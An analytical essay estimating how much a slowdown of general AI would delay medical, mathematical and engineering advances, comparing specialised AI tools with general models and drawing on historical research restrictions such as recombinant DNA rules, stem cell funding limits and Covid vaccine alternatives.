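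Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 examples and then narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Anthropic says this sort of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

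Even if that is right, the agents saved a few months at most, at the start of a long process. Nobody knows what the enzyme does. Amodei suspects it could be a new way to edit genes, but Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says the results do not demonstrate gene editing. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing", though he did so in Anthropic's own announcement.

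The 25-year delay with CRISPR came after biologists had seen the repeats, so discovering a pattern may not mean much by itself. A general AI that shortened such a delay would be far more valuable than one that found the repeats a few months sooner. Claude hasn't yet done anything comparable.

Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. His group had used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own.

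Mestre had also been using Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. No public evidence lets outsiders decide between these accounts.

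Who is right may not matter much for the question of delay. Even if Claude made the discovery independently, a small university group had made it first, and if Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, it added even less. Either way, without Anthropic's agents, other scientists would probably have heard about the enzymes when Mestre published his work, perhaps months later.

Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate, so his group did not work entirely without AI. By his account, though, he found the enzymes in 2022, before he started using it. Specialised software might also have come close, because biologists have had programs that search genomes for CRISPR-like repeats since the 2000s. The agents seem to have added the judgement that this pattern, among thousands of enzymes, was worth a closer look.

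The discovery also doesn't clearly belong to the general route. Claude isn't general AI, and biologists could probably keep using it to search databases under a policy that stopped companies from building stronger models. Any treatment that came out of this work would then count towards N.

### Estimating N and G from this record

For drug discovery, the record supports a fairly modest estimate of how far specialised AI has moved N. It saves perhaps two years before trials and seems to produce safer or better-behaved molecules, but it may or may not choose better targets. Rentosertib's Phase III trial will provide evidence on whether AI chooses better targets, because AI chose the drug's target as well as its molecule. One trial can't settle the question, and since more than half of ordinary drugs that reach Phase III pass it, a success would only slightly raise the estimated success rate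 for AI-chosen targets.

The estimate is probably too low for current software. Insilico's newest reported project produced a drug candidate in less than a year, while rentosertib took about 18 months from the discovery of its target. If newer tools also identify better targets, the improvement won't appear in Phase II results for several years. The estimate could also be too high, because companies announce their fastest projects and say less about those that stalled. The tracker lists one AI drug that its developer dropped in Phase I and another that failed in Phase IIa, but projects that end before trials often go unreported.

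G is much harder to estimate because general AI doesn't exist yet. Claude's enzyme search is weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all of a scientist's work, including choosing targets, designing experiments and learning from the results. We can't conclude from today's models that general AI would save only a few months, or from a quick database search that it would compress decades of medicine into a few years.

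A better test would compare drugs whose targets came from a general model with drugs whose targets came from specialised tools or human scientists. If general models raised the Phase II pass rate from the usual 28% to 50%, researchers would need results from about 35 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. On rentosertib's schedule, a project that began in October 2026 would first test its drug in people in spring 2029, and Phase II results would come later. Governments that decide on a slowdown before then will not have this evidence.

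## Specialised against general systems in engineering and mathematics

It will be years before anyone can compare drugs whose targets came from general models with drugs from specialised tools. Mathematics doesn't need patient trials, and both kinds of system have already worked on similar problems there. The general systems are language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can also write a letter or plan a holiday. They are the closest thing to general AI that anyone can test, so their record gives some idea of how far apart N and G might be.

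### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six hard problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024, two specialised systems together scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five students solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

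AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It searches through possible steps until it has a complete proof, then trains on that proof, which helps it solve harder problems. To provide enough training problems, Google adapted its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then trained for weeks before the contest. People still had to translate the contest problems by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

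AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests extra points to add to a diagram, with a conventional program that works out what follows. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The formal language its designers had written could express only 88% of the problems. The system solved about 95% of those, so the language had become its main limit.

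General models reached medal standard about a year after specialised systems, and then overtook them. In July 2025, a version of Gemini and an OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level, according to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. General models had been ahead for four months when *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the paper acknowledges AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

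The one-year gap is only approximate because the two contests had different problems. The specialised systems also drew on general AI research. AlphaProof started from a language model, and AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini. If work on general models had stopped a few years earlier, DeepMind would have had to build both systems with weaker language models.

Some specialised software depends much less on general models. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, a program that uses rules of thumb to choose which extra points to add to a diagram. It solved 28 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems. Even a version that added points at random solved 25, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. HAGeo also solved geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each. General models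 can do far more kinds of mathematics, but a program that needs little computing power does very well on this kind, and a limit on training compute wouldn't affect it.

### From contests to open problems

Olympiad problems have known answers. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The owner of a website that listed the problems as open had missed those papers.

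Seven months later, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. An estimate of G for research mathematics based on GPT-5's performance in October 2025 would probably have been much too late.

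The most useful comparison for research concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow and which engineers use every day. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Euler equations describe the same kind of flow without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid down.

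### Specialised networks for fluid equations

In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), a team from several universities and Google DeepMind, used specialised neural networks to look for blow-ups in simpler fluid equations. They searched for self-similar solutions, in which the flow near the blow-up keeps the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up. This removes time as a variable, so the researchers need to find only one fixed shape and a number, λ, that describes how the shape scales. A network represents the shape, and training adjusts the network until the shape satisfies the equations almost exactly.

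Many of the solutions they found are unstable, meaning they occur only if the starting conditions are perfect. Ordinary simulations tend to miss them because the slightest error pushes the flow away from the blow-up. Mathematicians expect any self-similar blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations away from walls to be unstable too, so the team was developing methods for that harder problem.

One of their results shows how this kind of progress adds up. The CCF equation is a simplified, one-dimensional model of a fluid, and mathematicians can add friction of adjustable strength α. They want to know whether blow-ups still happen when α is between 0.5 and 1. A solution with scaling number λ suggests that they do for any strength up to

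$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

An earlier solution had λ ≈ 0.606, which gives a limit of about 0.62. The team's new solution has λ ≈ 0.470, which raises the limit to about 0.68 and covers roughly another tenth of the open range.

These solutions are numerical candidates, and mathematicians would still have to prove that exact solutions exist nearby. The networks also needed a lot of expert set-up. Wang and colleagues built in each problem's symmetries and the way the flow should behave far from the centre, then used early results to improve the design. They stress that they built the networks to find particular new solutions, not to solve equations in general.

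### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general model had found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 copies of the model first worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 copies on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of work for one copy. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

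People set up this work differently from the work with the neural networks. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and started with easier versions of it. They began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this. Even without any access, the company would have learned where to use its computing power from hearing that a related problem had just been solved.

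OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that two of the four alternatives in the official problem statement permit this. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The general model doesn't seem to have continued the neural networks' line of work. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) divides research on blow-ups into two main methods, self-similar solutions and vortex layer cascades. It lists several of the people behind the neural networks under the first method and OpenAI under the second.

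A cascade consists of infinitely many layers of swirling fluid, each much smaller and faster than the one before. Each layer stretches the next and makes it spin harder. This can all happen in a finite time because the steps get shorter. If the first step takes a time T and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is

$$T + \frac{T}{2} + \frac{T}{4} + \cdots = 2T$$

Real constructions shrink the steps in more complicated ways. Mathematicians track the position, shape and strength of each layer with much simpler equations, and use the outside force to cancel the resulting errors.

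Before OpenAI's announcement, Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and their collaborators had used cascades to produce blow-ups in several fluid equations. In November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) used the method to construct a blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force. Buckmaster writes in the paper that the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa laid the foundation.

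If a policy had held back general models, the nearest alternative would probably have been mathematicians working on cascades, rather than the specialised networks. These mathematicians may not have been far behind. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Postponing the general model by five years might therefore have delayed a proof by only a year or two.

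It is hard to be sure, partly because the mathematicians' own work wasn't clearly independent of general models. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and the company supported the collaboration behind the Euler paper. The year between the neural networks and OpenAI's proof is also a looser comparison than the Olympiad one, since the networks had made progress on simpler equations and their developers never claimed to have solved Navier–Stokes.

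### A proof with and without AI

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 about how irregularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. He admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the result.

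Within hours, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI, according to Understanding AI. Masullo had been showing it to other mathematicians for months, and they were still working through it in late November.

The effect of a policy here depends almost entirely on whether Masullo is right. If he is, N and G are nearly the same, and postponing Claude by five years would have delayed a proof only until he finished his draft and convinced other people. If his proof has a serious gap, the delay could have been the full five years. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

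Other forecasters were surprised too. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. If experts can be this wrong about G in mathematics, and few of them knew about Masullo's work on the other route, estimates of both dates for a disease should probably have very wide ranges.

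### What cheap checking can and can't do

General models probably made such fast progress in mathematics partly because Lean can reject their invalid arguments without human review. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for a person to read, but independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm within about a day that every step was valid.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the real problem. When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also released a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up without any outside force. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed the statement for either proof. The Navier–Stokes paper also depended on an unreleased numerical certificate.

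A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's September paper with its code and finds places where the paper claims more than the code proves. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team reported the mismatch, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If he is right, the result stands, but readers can't rely on the paper to explain it.

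The quality of AI mathematics is harder to judge without a Lean proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected fourteen others.

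Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how reliable the model is or which kinds of problem are still hard for it.

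Even a correct proof may not bring much benefit immediately. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and the Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans". Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft. But engineers already use the equations successfully, and knowing that solutions can blow up doesn't help them design a better wing. The practical benefit would come from the ideas in the proof, which a person or a later model would first have to extract.

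### Weather, materials and fusion

Weather forecasts are easy to check against the weather that follows, but text isn't much help in making them. The useful information is in decades of measurements of temperature, pressure and wind. Conventional forecasts use supercomputers to solve physical equations. GraphCast, a specialised neural network from Google DeepMind, instead learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. In DeepMind's 2023 tests, it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of measures and ran in about a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since 2025.

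Language models are poorly suited to producing a weather forecast directly, because the output is millions of numbers rather than a few pages of text. A general model could, however, design a better specialised one. General AI would then improve forecasts through a specialised system, so it makes little sense to look for a date when one overtook the other, as one can for the Olympiad. General AI's advantage would depend on how much better it was than meteorologists at designing forecasting software. It would still have the same gaps in its measurements, for instance over the oceans.

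Checking is much harder in materials science. GNoME, another DeepMind program, predicted hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals. An automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, then reported that its robots had made dozens of new materials in less than three weeks. Robert Palgrave of University College London and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In their view, the laboratory's software had misidentified most of them, and the rest were already known. The Berkeley team defended its work. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, looked through GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

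A general model might have interpreted the Berkeley measurements better, but someone would still have had to make and test each material. A new battery material, for example, has to survive repeated charging. If each cycle takes four hours, a thousand cycles take five and a half months, however the material was designed. A model that could predict the result from the first few cycles would save most of that time, but researchers could train a specialised model to do this too.

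Specialised AI is useful in fusion research for controlling plasma, the extremely hot gas inside a reactor. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and reported in 2022 that it had controlled the plasma in a real experimental reactor. The network adjusts the reactor's magnets thousands of times a second. A language model that needs several seconds to answer couldn't adjust them that fast, though it might write a better control program.

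Better plasma control would remove only one of the obstacles to a fusion power station. Engineers also need walls that can withstand years of neutron bombardment, a supply of fuel, and an affordable plant design. Even a large gap between specialised and general systems in plasma control might therefore make little difference to when fusion supplies electricity.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

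These cases partly support the idea that general models overtake specialised ones where answers are easy to check and there is plenty of text to learn from. Mathematics meets both conditions. Weather forecasting meets only the first, and specialised networks do well there, which suggests that easy checking isn't enough for general models to overtake them. Materials science has plenty of published papers, but checking a new compound takes laboratory work, and a mistake can go unnoticed until other experts look at the data.

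The evidence from mathematics may therefore exaggerate what general AI would do for engineering. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even if it does, engineering designs, unlike proofs, must still be tested and built. As with drug trials, these slow stages would limit how much time general AI could save over a specialised tool. Suppose a new kind of power plant needs 3 years of design and 17 years of testing and construction. If a specialised tool could halve the design time today and a general AI could eliminate it, postponing general AI by five years would delay the plant by only a year and a half.

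That calculation assumes that both routes lead to the same plant. The Navier–Stokes result gives some reason to doubt this, because the general model succeeded with a different method from the one built into the specialised networks. A general AI might similarly find a plant design that is much quicker to test and build. If that design cut the 17 years to 10, and the specialised tool could only speed up work on the old design, the same postponement would delay the plant by the full five years.

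## Cases in which one research route was closed or held back

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers pursued both routes at the same time. But governments and scientists have sometimes restricted a line of research, and patients then had to wait for a substitute or for the restriction to end.

The formula for D also applies to these cases, if G is the date when the restricted route would have delivered without the restriction and N is the date for its substitute. Historical records show when patients got a treatment, but we have to estimate when they would have got it without the restriction, and that estimate is usually the least reliable part of the calculation.

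### Human insulin

In 1973, biologists in California showed that they could join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, might allow bacteria to make human proteins such as insulin. At the time, people with diabetes used insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

Some biologists feared that the altered bacteria could make people ill. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause until an international meeting could discuss the danger, according to the FDA's history of human insulin. They met in 1975 at Asilomar, in California. A National Academies timeline records that the participants proposed that research go ahead with safeguards, and that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

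Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, explains that the guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment for the laboratory and a level of biological containment for the bacteria and the DNA they carried. Experiments with genes from human cells required some of the strictest precautions, because the extracted DNA might include something dangerous that nobody had identified.

Three teams were trying to make insulin this way. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Axel Ullrich copied the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March 1977 and repeated the work with another carrier, which NIH certified on 18 April. The university announced the result on 23 May. The rules therefore delayed the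 team by roughly two months at this step and led Ullrich to use a carrier that was technically inferior and less safe.

The Harvard team lost more time. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for about seven months in 1976 and 1977. When the team was ready to work with the human gene in 1978, it had to use a high-security laboratory in England, where it copied rat insulin DNA by mistake.

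Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest rules because its partners at the City of Hope medical centre built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. Synthetic DNA fell under lighter rules because it contained nothing unknown. Chemists already knew the order of insulin's 51 amino acids, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would produce it. In August 1978, the team combined two protein chains made by bacteria into human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly then scaled up production and ran the trials, and the FDA approved the product in October 1982.

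The lighter rules were probably not the only reason Genentech won. The Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) compares the three teams and emphasises incentives and focus. Genentech had no income and needed a product to sell, whereas university scientists could also build careers on what they learned about genes.

The pause and the rules may have delayed human insulin by a few months to two years. Two years passed between the call for a pause and the guidelines, but the teams could not have made full use of that time because fast methods for reading DNA appeared only in 1977 and chemists were still learning to build genes quickly. The Harvard team had bacteria making a precursor of rat insulin by mid-1978. With easier access to the human gene, it might have beaten Genentech, though probably only by months. Any winner would still have needed a company to turn the result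 into an approved drug, which took Lilly four years.

Patients lost even less than this suggests. Pig insulin differs from human insulin by a single amino acid, and later trials found little difference in how well the two controlled blood sugar. By 1982, the Danish company Novo was also selling human insulin made without recombinant DNA, by replacing that amino acid in pig insulin. As long as there were enough pigs to meet demand, even a permanent ban on recombinant DNA would hardly have delayed human insulin.

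### Embryonic and reprogrammed stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can in theory become any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to replace cells destroyed by disease. The cells are controversial because deriving a new line of them destroys an embryo two to four days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to lines that already existed. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

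Under the policy, scientists could still use federal money to study the older lines and private money to study new ones, so the think tank ITIF (2012) overstates it by describing it as a ban on federal funding for this research. But *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, in The Scientist, reports that privately funded work required a separate laboratory with new staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, a biologist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said he was limiting his effort in the field.

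In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect by using citations to compare how much American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries before and after it. American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, which they attribute to elite American institutions and to scientists who worked with partners abroad.

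If output was 35 to 40% below normal from August 2001 to the end of 2003, the United States lost the equivalent of 10 to 12 months' work in the field. Scientists elsewhere carried on, so the whole field probably lost less. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased worldwide funding by prompting state governments, companies and charities to step in. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and might not have done so if federal money had been available. If so, N′ was earlier than N for some of this work.

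A substitute for embryonic stem cells appeared while the limits were in force. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes. By the end of 2007, his group and an American one had done the same with human cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells.

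There is little reason to credit the American limits with this discovery. Yamanaka worked in Japan, and he found the right genes by studying which ones were active in embryonic stem cells. A worldwide halt to embryonic research would probably have delayed the substitute as well.

Trials have now tested both kinds of cell in patients with Parkinson's disease, who gradually lose the brain cells that produce dopamine. Surgeons inject replacement cells into the brain. The table compares the leading treatment of each kind. Trial details come from *Clinical trial highlights*, *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* and *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson’s Disease*, and movement scores come from *A new dawn for Parkinson’s disease*.

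| | Amchepry (iPS cells) | Bemdaneprocel (embryonic cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Sumitomo Pharma, with Kyoto University | BlueRock Therapeutics |
| First trial began | 2018, Japan | 2021, United States and Canada |
| Patients in first trial | 7 | 12 |
| Average improvement in movement score | 9.5 points | 23 points at the higher dose |
| Position in late 2026 | Conditional approval in Japan | Phase III trial, with 102 patients planned |

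Japan's health ministry announced the approval in March 2026, and also approved sheets of iPS heart cells to treat heart failure (The Japan News, *Japan Approves World’s 1st iPS Cell-based Treatment*, 2026). The first Parkinson's patient treated after the approval, a woman in her fifties, had the operation in early October, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*.

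The iPS route may have come first mainly because Japan requires less evidence before approval. Officials judged Amchepry's effectiveness on six patients, four of whom improved, according to The Japan News' *iPS Cell Products for Parkinson’s, Heart Disease OK’d for Commercialization* (2026). Sumitomo has up to seven years to collect more data and apply for full approval. BlueRock is instead comparing its treatment with sham surgery. None of the early trials had a placebo group, so their movement scores can't show which cells work better, or even whether either kind works.

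To estimate D, suppose BlueRock's embryonic-cell treatment works and wins approval in 2029. If the funding limits set embryonic research back by one year, the treatment would otherwise have arrived in 2028. Japanese patients would already have had iPS cells by then, so D is zero for them. If the limits set the research back by their full length, about seven and a half years, the treatment would otherwise have arrived in 2021, and D for Japanese patients is nearly five years. American patients can't yet get either treatment outside a trial. If BlueRock's reaches them first, D for them is the full delay the limits caused.

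The shorter delay is more plausible. BlueRock's cells come from H9, a line derived in 1998, so the limits never cut off federal money for work on it. Twelve years also passed between the end of the limits and BlueRock's first trial. Biologists spent much of that time learning to grow the right type of brain cell in large, safe batches, which they had to do for iPS cells too.

Other uses of stem cells have also moved slowly, even with federal money available. By December 2024, companies and hospitals had treated more than 1,200 patients in trials of 83 products made from either kind of cell, according to *Gene and Cell Therapy in Regenerative Medicine*. One of the most advanced is zimislecel, a treatment for type 1 diabetes. In January 2026, its developer, Vertex, said it had enrolled all the trial's patients but had postponed the remaining doses because of a manufacturing question (Vertex,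 2026).

### Covid-19 vaccines

Nobody restricted messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry instructions for the body to make a viral protein. But regulators also authorised vaccines based on older technologies, so we can exclude the mRNA vaccines and look at the others. These were viral-vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to deliver a gene for the protein, protein vaccines, which contain the protein itself, and inactivated vaccines, which contain killed virus.

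| Technology | First UK authorisation | Days after mRNA | First US authorisation | Days after mRNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | 2 December 2020 (Pfizer–BioNTech) | 0 | 11 December 2020 (Pfizer–BioNTech) | 0 |
| Viral vector | 30 December 2020 (Oxford–AstraZeneca) | 28 | 27 February 2021 (Johnson & Johnson) | 78 |
| Protein | 3 February 2022 (Novavax) | 428 | 13 July 2022 (Novavax) | 579 |
| Inactivated virus | 14 April 2022 (Valneva) | 498 | None | n/a |

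Based on these dates, a first vaccine without mRNA would have come four weeks later in the UK and eleven weeks later in the United States. Some countries would have had no delay. Russia registered a viral-vector vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial had begun, and the United Arab Emirates approved a Chinese inactivated vaccine in early December.

A first authorisation matters little if few doses are available. By the end of March 2021, the UK had given about 35 million doses, about 20 million of them Oxford–AstraZeneca. It had reached 20 million doses in total around the end of February. Without mRNA vaccines, and with the same supply of Oxford–AstraZeneca, the UK would therefore have been about a month behind, similar to the delay implied by the authorisation dates.

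In the United States, the dates understate the delay. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by 12 April 2021. They had received that many mRNA doses by about 9 January, three months earlier, and by April the total had reached about 190 million. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine needed one dose rather than two, which narrows the gap a little. Manufacturing errors and a rare clotting disorder soon limited its use.

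Effectiveness also differed between the vaccines. English health officials estimated that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine prevented 88% of symptomatic infections with the Delta variant, compared with 67% for AstraZeneca's. The figures for hospital admission were 96% and 92%. The AstraZeneca vaccine therefore provided about 76% of Pfizer's protection against symptomatic illness and 96% of its protection against hospital admission. It was a poorer substitute for younger adults because of the clotting disorder, which led the UK to offer a different vaccine to people under 30, and later to those under 40. Without mRNA vaccines, they would have had to accept the risk or wait.

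The British estimate is more reliable, because the substitute was in wide use there from January 2021. The American estimate could be too high. The US government had ordered 300 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and a large American trial reported good results in March 2021, but the company never applied for US authorisation. Without mRNA vaccines, AstraZeneca would almost certainly have applied, and Johnson & Johnson might have had more help with manufacturing.

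Either estimated delay could have been much longer if one more project had failed. Merck abandoned two viral-vector vaccines in January 2021, and the University of Queensland dropped a protein vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests. If AstraZeneca's had failed too, the UK's first vaccine without mRNA would have been Johnson & Johnson's, on 28 May 2021, almost six months after Pfizer's. If all viral-vector vaccines had failed for a common reason, the wait would have been fourteen months. The American government had paid for several technologies at once partly to guard against such failures, much as Nelson had recommended for fighter aircraft.

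### When the substitute is worse

German energy policy is an example of fast replacement by a poor substitute. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany closed almost half of its reactors within months and planned to close the rest. Homes and factories still had electricity, so D for electricity was zero in the formula.

In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had made up most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at €3 to 8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning coal.

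A 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher figure of about $12 billion a year. It estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from local air pollution, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes. It also found that the lower accident risk and savings on waste were worth far less than this cost. Such estimates depend heavily on modelling choices, as the large revision shows, but both versions found that the substitute did serious harm.

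Germany also built a great deal of wind and solar power during these years. It would probably have built most of it anyway, and if the reactors had kept running, the new power would have replaced coal. Coal plants filled the gap left by the reactors because they already existed and had spare capacity. Similarly, if a policy stopped the best route to a treatment, hospitals might go on using an older drug that helps patients less.

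Some patients have no older treatment to go back to. In September 1999, eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investors lost interest in the field. A few years later, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia caused by the virus that carried the new gene into their cells. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, when it approved Luxturna for a rare form of blindness. People with that condition had no effective treatment during those eighteen years.

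Only part of that time counts as delay, because the early treatments were dangerous and researchers needed years to find safer viruses. James Wilson, who led the trial in which Gelsinger died, later ran the laboratory that discovered one of them. Novartis uses it in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease. If investors had stayed, the search might have gone faster, but nobody can say by how many years.

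### Why the famous cases mislead

When the delay was short, the substitute was already well advanced. Chemists had been working on synthetic DNA before Genentech needed it, and pig insulin had kept people alive for half a century. The Oxford team had already tried its viral vector in a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and Johnson & Johnson's approach came from its work on Ebola. Governments then spent billions on Covid vaccines, and trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus.

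The iPS route is the only one of these substitutes that barely existed when the restriction began. Its first product won approval nearly twenty-five years after Bush's announcement, in one country and based on evidence from a few patients. The iPS route may well be a better guide than the vaccines to how long a new approach to Alzheimer's disease would take.

People also remember the cases that turned out well. Suppose governments have restricted 30 research routes, and a good substitute soon appeared for 10 of them. If historians write about 80% of these successes but only 20% of the other cases, readers will find 8 successes and 4 failures. They will conclude that substitution works two times out of three, when the true rate is one in three. In general, if successes are k times as likely as failures to attract attention, then

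$$\text{odds in the famous cases} = k \times \text{true odds}$$

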